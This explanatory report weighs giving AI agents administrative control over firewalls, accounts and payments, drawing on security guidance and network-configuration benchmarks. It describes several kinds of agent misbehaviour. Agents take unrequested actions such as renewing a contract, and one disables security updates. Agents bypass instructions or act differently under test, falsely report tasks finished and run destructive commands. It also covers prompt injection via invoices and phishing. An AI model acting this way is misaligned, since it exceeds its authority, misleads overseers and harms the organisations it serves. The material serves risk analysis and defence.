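# Should AI agents be given administrative control over firewalls, accounts and finances?

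## What it means to give an AI agent administrative control

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools it is connected to. A language model by itself only produces text, but one connected to an email account, a company's bank account or the console that runs its servers can send messages, pay bills and switch machines off. Developers are building such connections quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools take actions instead of looking up information.

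Administrative control is the power to change how a system works, change who may use it, or move what it holds, rather than only read it. Organisations have long given this power to network engineers, help-desk staff and accountants, and for decades also to scripts that run unattended at night. Someone can give it to an AI agent simply by copying a password or key into the agent's settings, and the agent can then do whatever that password or key allows.

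### One action, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a 4,200-euro invoice from its cleaning contractor. The program that runs the agent, usually called the host or harness, sends the model this request and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, its function and the details it needs, which for a payment tool might be a payee, an amount and a reference. The model replies with a structured call, which names one tool and fills in those details. At this point the model has only produced text, and no payment has been made.

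The host then turns those lines into a request to the bank and attaches a credential, meaning a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that a request is allowed. The bank's server checks the credential and, if it passes, makes the payment. The host adds the server's answer to what the model reads, and the model chooses its next call, perhaps to mark the invoice as paid in the accounts. The loop repeats until the model makes no more calls or the host stops it.

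A bank checks less than people tend to assume before it carries out a request. One common credential is the bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as a token that anyone who holds it can use. Each token has a scope, which lists the actions and resources it is valid for. The server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and unrevoked, and that its scope covers the request. It returns the error "invalid_token" if the token is invalid and "insufficient_scope" if the scope is too small. Otherwise, it serves the request. Each service defines its own scopes, so one bank may offer a dozen and another only two.

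The system checks the credential but not the purpose of the payment, and most of the difficulty in this subject follows from that. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices the company's subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, every component lets the payment through, even though nobody asked for the renewal, which is a contract. OpenAI expects an employee to recognise a new commitment and ask someone, and conventional payment software to stop because the renewal matches none of its rules. The agent, however, may infer that renewing serves its task and go ahead.

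The same credential carries more risk in an agent than in a script because an agent can choose any action the credential allows. A script takes only the actions its author wrote into it, so surplus permissions go unused unless someone steals the credential. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies describes an imaginary company that gives an update agent write access across its file system so that it can install patches. Someone asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, since its write access also lets it delete the logs, and the company loses records that an investigator might later need.

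Designers can narrow the gap. OpenAI recommends tokens that each represent one task, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials valid for a particular resource and action. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) go further and propose attaching conditions, such as expiry after ten seconds, and evaluating them at every request. They do so because an ordinary token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, while an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed. Even then, the receiving system compares the request with rules written beforehand, so the renewal goes through if the rules allow it.

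### What the control covers

A firewall is a device or program that controls which traffic may enter or leave a network. An agent with administrative control over one can open a port, which lets outside machines connect to a particular service inside. A rule limited to the contractor's address lets the contractor reach the file server, but a rule that is too broad lets anyone on the internet reach it as well.

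Administrative control over accounts includes, for example, the ability to reset a user's password. Whoever holds the new password can use that person's email, payroll and shared files, so a reset for the wrong caller gives away everything the account can reach. Control over finances includes the ability to send transfers. A company can close a firewall port again by itself, but getting money back usually depends on the recipient or a bank.

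Cloud servers and databases also belong on the list, though the title question doesn't mention them. Companies rent them from a provider and manage them through the same kind of request, and a single request can delete a database. Most of the reported errors by agents with administrative control, including deleted databases, occurred there, so conclusions about firewalls, accounts and finances have to rest partly on that evidence.

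OpenAI offers a useful measure for comparing grants as different as these, called the "maximum completed effect". It is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An agent that can write firewall rules but needs an engineer to activate them has a small maximum completed effect. If the agent can also activate the rules, its maximum completed effect is much larger, even though the agent and its instructions are the same.

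### Borrowed logins and separate identities

Whoever sets up an agent has to decide whose credential it will use. The quick way is to lend it their own. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for swapping one token for another, calls this impersonation, because the receiving system cannot tell the agent from the person within the rights that the token covers. The standard's alternative is delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the token can name both the agent and the person it represents.

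When an agent uses an employee's login to open a firewall port, the log records the action under her name, and nobody can tell from it whether she or the agent did it. Nudge Security, which tracks AI use in its customers' systems, found that agents often run this way, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). An agent that a sales manager builds can reach whatever the manager can reach, and may keep that access after the manager changes jobs.

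The identity an agent runs under also affects how far the organisation can limit it. If the agent uses an employee's password, the security team cannot give it fewer permissions than she has, and the simplest way to shut it out is to change her password. If the agent has its own identity, the team can give it far fewer permissions than the employee and switch it off without disrupting her work. The Australian guidance therefore recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys, and Ibrahim and Li say that agents should never impersonate users.

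A borrowed login does, however, limit the agent to what one person may do. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that IT leaders told the security company Delinea they use borrowed logins for that reason, though an employee may have collected permissions over many years. An agent with its own identity that serves a whole office has no such limit. A clerk who may not access the firewall logs can ask an agent that may, just as the request in the patching scenario comes from a user outside the privileged IT group. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Ibrahim and Li propose checking every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority that the person has passed to it. A separate identity alone makes an agent traceable and makes limits possible, but someone still has to set those limits.

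Many organisations do not follow this advice. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Thirty-six per cent of organisations assigned agents a dedicated identity, 43% used a shared or generic service account, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity; many did more than one of these. Effort may partly explain this. At 43% of organisations, arranging credentials for a typical agent took between one and ten days of engineering work, whereas pasting in an existing key takes a minute.

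### Four levels of authority

"Access to the bank account" can mean several quite different things. It helps to separate four levels, here for the cleaning contractor's invoice.

| Level of authority | What the agent may do | The 4,200-euro invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look at data and report on it | Compares the invoice with the purchase order and points out that the hours do not match |
| Propose | Prepare a change that a person must carry out | Fills in a payment draft; an accountant submits it |
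| Act after approval | Submit an action, which waits until a person allows it | Requests the payment; the bank sends it once a manager approves |
| Act alone within limits | Complete an action with nobody looking, inside limits that the system enforces | Pays at once, because the contractor is on the list of payees and the sum is under the cap |

Banks already offer something close to these levels as settings on a token. Revolut, which lets companies run their accounts through software, has a READ scope, a WRITE scope that includes preparing payment drafts, and a PAY scope for starting transactions. Under Revolut's *payment drafts* guide, software fills in the details and a person then submits them in the app, which is almost exactly a "propose" grant. Mercury, which provides accounts to businesses, has a version of the next level up. In Mercury's *Request to send money*, the software queues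 a payment, and someone other than the token's creator must approve it. Without that rule, the engineer who built the agent could also approve its payments.

The top level needs more care, because permission to pay without approval does not by itself limit payments. Mercury's *Getting Started* page describes a read-and-write token that can start transactions without an administrator's approval and can also manage recipients, so it can add a new payee and pay it. Mercury requires a fixed list of network addresses for such a token, but that restricts where requests come from, not who receives the money or how much. Mercury also offers custom tokens with narrower scopes. An organisation that gives an agent the broad token and writes "only pay known suppliers" in the agent's instructions has still granted authority without limits.

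The levels apply to actions rather than to whole agents, so one invoice agent might read every account, propose payments to new suppliers, and act alone on repeat bills under 500 euros. Even the lowest level carries risk. OpenAI notes that a disclosure of sensitive data cannot always be undone, and an agent that can read the accounts and also send email could disclose their contents. At the top level, limits catch only the problems their author thought of. The subscription renewal would get past a cap on the amount and a list of approved vendors, but a person at the approval stage might notice it.

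### Terms for limiting and withdrawing authority

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. For the cleaning invoice, that means permission to make one payment but not to add payees. A hard limit is a cap or ban enforced by the system that carries out the action, such as a bank's refusal to send more than 5,000 euros a day on a given token. A cap written only in the agent's instructions is not a hard limit, because the model can misread it, lose track of it or reason its way around it. An approval gate makes an action wait until a person allows it.

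Prompt injection means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. A fraudster might add a line in tiny type to a supplier's invoice, telling the agent to use a new account number. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation, because the fraudster has no authority over the company's money but gets the agent to act with the authority of the person who set it to work. The bank receives a valid token with the right scope, so it has no reason to refuse the payment.

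Revocation means withdrawing an agent's authority so that systems stop accepting its requests. OpenAI distinguishes this from stopping the agent. Ending a task can leave a valid token at another service, and cancelling a token does not halt work already under way. Short-lived tokens help less than their expiry times suggest. For example, Revolut's access tokens last 40 minutes, but the software also receives a refresh token that it can use to get new ones.

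### How common such grants are in late 2026

*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, compared with 22% at smaller ones. The share at the larger organisations was 27% a year earlier. These figures measure use of all kinds of agents, so one that summarises documents counts as much as one that moves money.

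Figures on how much authority organisations give AI agents come mostly from the security industry. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reported in October on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year before. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a production environment, the live systems customers and staff depend on, with nobody checking its work. The share that have done so is probably lower. The Cloud Security Alliance found agents for infrastructure and IT operations at 41% of the organisations it surveyed. None of these figures separates firewall changes, password resets and payments from other work, so the number of organisations that have granted each of those powers is unknown.

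## The arguments for and against letting agents act

Most of the debate concerns the top two levels of authority, where an agent's own request is enough to open a port, reset a password or send money. Supporters and critics often have different agents and actions in mind, so they seem to disagree more than they do.

### Speed, volume and hours

Some harm is done before a person can decide how to respond. An attacker who takes over one laptop may reach the file server while the engineer on call is still reading the alert. Supporters argue that when an attack moves this fast, an automatic response does less damage than waiting, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, makes a version of this case in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published in May 2026. Attackers now use AI to find and exploit software flaws sooner, and the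 agency suggests that defenders use it to run several response plans in parallel when incidents coincide. The idea is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, wrote that failures which unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

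A fixed rule can respond automatically without an AI agent. It can cut off a laptop as soon as known malware appears on it, faster than a language model could and in the same way every time. An agent adds the ability to choose a response when no rule fits, but its reliability is hardest to establish in those cases. Minutes can matter in containment, which means cutting a device or account off from the rest of a network to stop an attack, but few administrative tasks, such as paying an invoice, are that urgent.

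Agents also work at night and can take on many cases at once. This matters most where nobody would otherwise do the work, as when a security team receives more alerts than it can read. Similarly, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent could challenge unfair charges or negotiate terms for people who cannot afford the lawyers, brokers and assistants that wealthy people use.

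More actions mean more to check, however. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), frequent or hurried approval requests can make reviews worse. An organisation that wants agents to act at that scale therefore has to choose which actions to let through without review. Some of the work may also be unnecessary, and in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian agency and its foreign partners suggest that organisations consider dropping low-value processes before handing them to an agent.

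In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) object to describing people as a bottleneck, because removing them also removes their sense of contributing something. This objection would apply even if agents never made mistakes.

### The comparison with human error

People pay invoices twice, reset the wrong password and take whole networks down with one mistyped command. Supporters of delegation conclude that an agent only has to do better than the staff who would otherwise do the job, not be perfect. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) partly concede this, because software has no moods and does not get hungry or tired, so it might treat customers more consistently than people do. They add that language models are inconsistent in a different way, since they can produce different results for similar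 cases.

Comparing agents with people is right, but it requires figures for both doing the same task under the same conditions, and those are hard to find. People can even disagree about whose error caused an incident. Amazon, for example, attributed an outage that involved its own AI tool to user error.

Average error rates can also hide the risk of many errors at once. Suppose clerks pay 1,000 invoices a month and get 1% wrong, each mistake independent of the others. The company can expect about ten errors a month, and more than twenty in fewer than one month out of 500. Now suppose copies of one agent do the work, and each month there is a 1% chance that something they share, such as a software update, makes them get every invoice wrong. The average is still ten errors a month, but the company might go perhaps eight years without an error and then make 1,000 wrong payments in one month.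 Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. The joint guidance includes a scenario in which one agent produces a false output, others accept it as true, and the fault spreads through the whole system.

When copies of an agent share a fault, an engineer can correct them all at once, which nobody can do with twenty clerks, and a cap on payments per hour limits the losses until then. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and the agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They also point out that an agent may act differently on identical prompts. Copies will therefore not always repeat each other's mistakes, but passing a test is also weaker evidence that an agent will behave correctly in use.

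An organisation can also compare an agent working alone with the same agent working alongside a person. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which the combination did better. Those systems assisted a user who was taking part, unlike an agent processing payments unsupervised overnight, and models have improved a good deal since. The results are a reason to test the combination as well, but they don't prove that it always does better.

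### Limits, instructions and hostile text

An organisation can limit software more exactly than it can limit an employee, because software can't exceed its token's scope, even for a good reason. An agent can also collect a new credential for every invoice with little delay, which no one would ask an accountant to do. The six agencies and OpenAI recommend short-lived credentials like these.

Critics reply that someone has to draw these limits, and granting broad access is less work. The joint guidance describes a plausible hypothetical case in which a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and can do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because the requests come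 from a trusted identity.

Even under careful limits, permitted actions can add up to something nobody wanted. The agencies give the example of an agent tasked with keeping a system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates because they require restarts. A company could try to prevent this with a written rule, such as "never disable updates", but the agencies warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to reach an objective. Agents may also behave differently during a test, so good conduct in testing does not show that they will follow the rule in use.

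Supporters have a good answer for rules of that kind, which is to make them hard limits instead of instructions. The server can refuse to disable updates, but it cannot enforce "pay only for what a sensible bookkeeper would buy", which is why the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example gets through. Much therefore depends on how much of the judgement in a task people can write as rules that a server can check. Such rules can capture most of the judgement in a firewall change that admits one address to one port for one hour, but very little of the judgement in deciding to cut off a supplier during a dispute.

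Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because outsiders can often write some of what an agent reads. The agencies describe phishing emails that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Even an agent that reads only internal firewall logs is not entirely safe, because logs record what outsiders send. The Australian Signals Directorate advises safeguards for logs that an organisation feeds to AI systems.

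Fraudsters also deceive people by letter, telephone and email. Injected instructions differ from ordinary fraud mostly in scale, because wording that works on one agent may work on every other agent built on the same model. Filters stop some of these instructions, but the agencies say only that strong controls on input can "partially mitigate" such risks. The risk is a strong argument against letting an agent both read messages from strangers and change payees, but a much weaker one against an agent that has only one of those abilities.

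### Refused access and borrowed passwords

Pattison and colleagues argue that people who are entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. Many websites block agents, but users and developers have got around the blocks by letting the agent drive a browser in which the user is already logged in, or by giving it the user's cookies, the small files that prove a login. The website then cannot tell the agent from its customer, so it cannot set limits for the agent. Similarly, an office employee who cannot get approved access for an agent may lend it her own login.

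A customer can arguably lend an agent access to her own shopping account, but an administrator's power over the company firewall belongs to the company, which can forbid its staff to pass it on. Even for customers the law is unsettled. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company, Pattison and colleagues see a standard forming under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the website. The argument that people will evade a ban also does not show how much access to allow. It is a good reason to offer them an approved route, and a route that lets an agent read data and propose changes may satisfy many of them. It will not satisfy everyone, so a company that stops there should expect some staff to give agents their passwords.

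### Who answers for a loss

Nobody can sue or dismiss an agent, so it lacks the usual incentives that make an accountant check a payee twice. The usual reply is that the organisation answers for the agent, just as it answers for its clerks, who seldom repay a misdirected transfer themselves. Pattison and colleagues point to agency law, the law on people who act for others, as a ready framework with duties of loyalty, care and obedience. The six agencies want organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies.

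Someone can be responsible for AI agents' mistakes without being able to find out what went wrong. In one scenario from the joint guidance, several agents share the work of approving payments. One plans, another retrieves information and a third acts. A wrong payment goes out, but the logs are fragmentary and nobody can establish which component or design choice was at fault. The manager is responsible for a decision that she cannot explain or prevent from recurring. Better records and a separate identity for each agent would help.

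Some critics object on moral grounds. Adewumi and colleagues side with those who want "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, to guide the use of AI in general. On that view, a person should take part in a decision that seriously affects someone, even if the organisation would pay for any mistake. How far this applies to office administration is debatable. It might well cover locking an employee out of her account on the day she is dismissed, but it would not cover renewing a certificate on a server.

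### The skill to step in

Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, but they still leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. He has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Both jobs become harder as the automation improves. Skills and knowledge of how the plant behaves fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may in effect be an inexperienced one. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an emergency allows no such time. Emergencies also tend to call for unusual actions, so he needs more skill than on a normal day.

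Human monitoring is not a reliable safeguard. Bainbridge, citing earlier studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether those decisions are right.

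This might carry over to AI agents. Suppose an agent handles all of a help desk's routine password resets and passes only the suspicious ones to staff. After a year, recent recruits would never have dealt with an ordinary caller, so they would have no one to compare the suspicious callers with.

Bainbridge accepted automation but suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical, and using automatic alarms for events too rare for anyone to watch for. She also remarked that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. An organisation can therefore preserve its staff's skills by investing in practice, but this uses up some of the staff time that many organisations adopt agents to save.

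Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and extend it. After approving many requests, users stop paying close attention. If developers then train models on those approvals, the training will favour confident-sounding plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next round of supervision worse. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds.

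Some of their evidence is indirect. Programmers' own accounts of losing attention and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model don't measure how well anyone supervises a payments agent. If the argument is right, it also weakens the case for the popular compromise of requiring human approval, which offers little protection once the approver has stopped reading.

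### What the cyber agencies advise

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced guidance it had written with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

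| Category | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent holds more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's |
| Design and configuration | Insecure choices at set-up leave openings | A system checks permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the old answer |
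| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread through connected agents and tools | Agents keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace or explain an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment and the logs do not show which one caused it |

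Read literally, the advice rules out giving agents administrative control over a company's main firewall or bank account. But the agencies also recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and human approval on top of agreement between several agents for high-stakes ones, which suggests they don't mean to exclude agents from such actions entirely. The caution is also provisional. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency, and they accept that an agent's independence may grow in stages. The advice rests on imagined scenarios and established security principles rather than measured error rates, so it is best treated as a sensible default, not as a finding about how often agents fail.

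The Australian Signals Directorate is more welcoming in its guide to AI in cyber defence, but it reaches nearly the same conclusion. It wants a person to approve "high impact or state-changing actions", and would let AI act alone only when the action is narrow, preapproved and reversible. Every new firewall rule changes a system's state, so the two requirements are compatible only if approval in advance counts as a person's approval. A person approves a type of action once, and the agent may then carry it out many times. This is close to the top level of authority, at which an agent acts alone within limits.

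### What "fully autonomous" means

The title of Mitchell and colleagues' 2025 paper might suggest that they would ban most agents with administrative control. Their definition is much narrower. The four co-authors, all at the AI company Hugging Face, describe five levels:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a developer wrote.
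3. The model chooses a tool and the details to give it.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes and runs new code, beyond the constraints that developers set.

Only a system at the fifth level is fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit in building one, and they see a better balance of benefits and harms in systems that leave people some control. An invoice agent with a fixed payment tool is at the fourth level, so they do not reject it outright, but they warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain the account. An agent that manages servers by writing and running its own scripts may be much closer to the fifth level, even if its job sounds more routine.

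In 1980, American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This false alarm is a good argument for having a person check a warning before an irreversible action, but it is less relevant to a firewall rule that an engineer can delete.

Adewumi and colleagues also reject full autonomy, in a paper with a similar title, but they define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight. By that definition, a payments agent that nobody watches is not fully autonomous as long as it keeps to the goal it was given.

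Pattison and colleagues reply to Mitchell and her co-authors. They accept that agents bring risks of fraud, prompt injection and unclear accountability, but say they are defending agents that act within a delegated scope, with authenticated credentials and duties to the people they represent. The 2025 paper allows this kind of system, so their reply does little to rebut it. The main disagreement is over who has to prove what. Pattison and colleagues want a website that blocks an agent to show a concrete risk and use the least restrictive remedy. The cyber agencies expect whoever deploys an agent to show that the task is low-risk before it starts.

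### Facts, values and the choice of actions

Evidence could settle some of these disputes, such as how often agents and staff make mistakes on the same task, how much of the harm hard limits would have stopped, and how quickly supervisors lose the ability to step in. The answers will differ between firewalls and payments and will change as models improve, so a figure from 2025 may already be out of date.

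Other disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence. Two companies could agree that an agent makes fewer errors than their clerks on average, but has a small chance of causing a very large loss. A company with big reserves might reasonably accept that risk, while one that such a loss could bankrupt might reasonably refuse it. People also disagree about whether an employee is owed a human decision when she loses access to her account, and about whether work has a value beyond its output.

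Many disputes are only about which actions people have in mind. Someone who opposes "autonomous agents" because of irreversible transfers may not disagree with someone who supports them because of ten-minute blocks on suspicious addresses. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the system's design, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself, so a manager's signature does not make a bank transfer easier to reverse.

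Both sides might accept the Singapore Consensus's rule that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", with approval requirements loosening as an agent proves reliable. The rule does not specify how much evidence is enough, or for which tasks. An agent that has matched 10,000 invoices to purchase orders without a mistake has earned some trust in matching invoices, but that record is almost no evidence that it can be trusted to add a new payee.

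## Agents that configure firewalls and networks

The effect of a new firewall rule depends on the rules already in place, which may number in the hundreds on a large firewall, and on the network's other firewalls and routers, of which there may be many. This makes a firewall change harder to delegate than it looks, even though each rule is short and the firewall enforces it exactly as written.

### Why the order of rules matters

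A firewall rule names a source, a destination, a port and an action, which is either allow or deny. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents*, describe how routers use a list of such rules, which engineers call an access list. The router compares each piece of traffic with the rules from the top down, applies the first rule that matches and ignores the rest. Suppose a company protects its servers with four rules:

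| Position | Source | Destination | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payroll application | Database | 5432 | Allow |
| 2 | Anyone | Database | Any | Deny |
| 3 | Staff laptops | All servers | Any | Allow |
| 4 | Anyone | Anything | Any | Deny |

Rule 3 would let staff laptops reach the database, but rule 2 comes first and stops them. An administrator asks an agent to let an outside contractor reach the servers, and the agent writes a rule that allows traffic from the contractor's address to all servers. If the agent puts this rule at the top, the contractor can reach the database, because the firewall never gets as far as rule 2. If the rule goes just below rule 2, the contractor can reach every server except the database. If it goes at the bottom, it has no effect, because rule 4 has already denied the traffic.

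The new rule is the same in all three cases, and the firewall would accept it in each. According to Ding and colleagues, the common practice is to add new rules at the top, which in this case exposes the database.

The administrator's request doesn't settle where the rule should go, so a more capable model would not necessarily get it right. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and measures how often placement matters. Of 11,088 access lists on one university campus, 37.7% contained rules that gave opposite answers for some of the same traffic. The share was still 18.6% after excluding pairs in which one rule is a special case of the other. The paper's prototype looks for traffic that two placements would treat differently, shows the user an example and asks which result is right. Here it would ask whether the contractor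 should reach the database. So far the prototype compares only the top and bottom of a list, and the reported test used a small invented network.

People make the same mistake and notice only some of its effects. Ding and colleagues spoke to a university network operator who deploys new rules first and fixes conflicts when users report them. This catches rules that block too much, but users are unlikely to report that they can reach a database that should be off limits.

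### When a device accepts a change that is wrong for the network

A correctly placed rule can still fail because traffic usually crosses several devices and may have more than one route to its destination. Ding and colleagues explain that an allow rule must be in force at every point along every route the traffic may take, while a deny rule needs to be in force at only one point on each route. Suppose an agent blocks an attacker's address at the main firewall, and the firewall confirms the change. The confirmation shows only that this one device accepted the command. The attacker can still get in through a branch office with its own internet connection if nothing on that route blocks the address.

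*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which an agent nearly failed a task after overwriting one of its own settings. The agent had to control how routers reached three destinations. It entered settings for two of them on the same router, which accepted both, but the later setting replaced the earlier one because both applied to the same connection in the same direction. The agent discovered this when it looked up the routes on neighbouring routers. It restored the lost setting, made the other change on a different router, and finished on turn 19 of the 20 allowed.

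### What NetConfArena tested

Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University published NetConfArena in August 2026. It runs manufacturers' router software in an emulator, a program that imitates a network of physical devices. An agent can read a device's configuration, apply commands, run diagnostic commands, wait for the network to settle, and declare the task finished. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves, such as which route traffic takes, instead of comparing the agent's commands with a reference answer.

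The team built 96 task templates from manuals, tutorials and practice exercises, then made five versions of each by varying details such as addresses, giving 480 tasks. Four models attempted every task with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons longer before acting, for a total of 3,840 runs.

| Model | Thinking | Tasks passed | Average share of checks met | Runs in which the agent declared a wrong result finished |
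|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 4.6% | 33.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 9.4% | 45.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 23.3% | 65.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 42.1% | 72.8% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 65.6% | 91.4% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 79.4% | 93.3% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 85.2% | 96.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 73.8% | 86.2% | 9.8% |

An agent passed a task only if the final network met every check. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking met 96.1% of the checks on average, but left about one network in seven with at least one fault. For a network in use, the share of tasks passed is a better guide than the average share of checks met, because a firewall that exposes a database is unsafe even if it handles all other traffic correctly.

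The last column matters most for an agent that acts alone, because people might not look at the network again after the agent reports success. When Qwen3-8B with thinking declared a task finished, it was wrong about five times in six. The best setting was wrong in roughly one declaration out of 23. It also used up its 20 turns without declaring anything in 23.5% of its runs, though in about half of those the network already met every check. An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence, even when the agent could test its work.

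Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four types:

- **Missing knowledge.** An agent that had to combine several routes into one used a workaround from a different routing protocol, and disturbed settings that the network needed.
- **Hesitation.** Some agents repeated the same checks until they had too few turns left to finish the work.
- **Giving up.** Some agents declared the task finished after an error message without having changed anything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this in 7.9% of its runs with thinking on and never with thinking off, which accounts for much of the difference between its two scores.
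- **Departing from the instructions.** One agent replaced the addresses it had been given with a numbering scheme of its own. The resulting configuration was coherent, but it was not the one the task asked for.

The last type would be especially harmful on a firewall, where a valid rule with the wrong address opens or blocks the wrong machine.

The hidden tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the task explicitly forbids it, so an agent could pass while cutting off an unrelated part of the network or leaking routes to outsiders. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may make the pass rates too high. But the rates probably understate what agents can now do, because the team did not test the strongest models of late 2026. The tasks use small networks and concern routing and private connections between sites. Some include access lists, mainly to select routes, but no category covers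 firewall rules.

### What NetAgentBench adds

In *NetAgentBench*, published in April, Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026) found much lower success rates with older models. They gave GPT-5 and three other models up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per task, at three levels of difficulty taken from professional certificates for network engineers. GPT-5 succeeded in 24.0% of its runs, and the other three models in between 5.3% and 12.0%. GPT-5's success rate was 60% on the basic task, 13.3% at the intermediate level and 16.7% at the expert level. Twabi and colleagues report 25 attempts per task, but their percentages fit 15 attempts at each of five tasks, so the 60% probably represents nine successes in 15 attempts.

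The tests that produced the 24.0% and 85.2% scores used different models, tasks and limits, and only NetAgentBench includes finding and repairing faults. The difference between the scores therefore doesn't measure four months of progress.

NetAgentBench is more useful for what it records while an agent works. Twabi and colleagues count a "meltdown" when an agent shows any of several warning signs, such as entering the same command four times in a row or three destructive commands within five. GPT-5 had the highest meltdown rate, 38.7%, mostly because of destructive commands. Llama-3.3 had the lowest, 21.3%, but it gave up after 3.6 turns on average, so it had little time to do damage. On a live network, each destructive command would affect users even if the agent later repaired the damage, and a test that checks only the final state misses this harm.

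Repeating a correct change can also interrupt a connection. Twabi and colleagues describe a set of commands that first silences all of a router's connections to its neighbours and then turns one back on. The commands work on a new router, but running them again on a working one can briefly interrupt the connection. An agent could cause such an interruption by retrying a step it wrongly believes failed.

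### Tests closer to firewall rules

More recent work separates writing a rule from deciding whether it is safe. *Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, September 2026) found that GPT-5.5 correctly translated 99.2% of 500 plain-English requests into structured network rules. The requests named places and addresses explicitly, so the model did not have to work out which machines an administrator meant. Small models that a company can run on its own computers did worse. Masood and Nofal added an automatic check for invented addresses and missing clauses, but 5.6% of the translations that passed it were still wrong.

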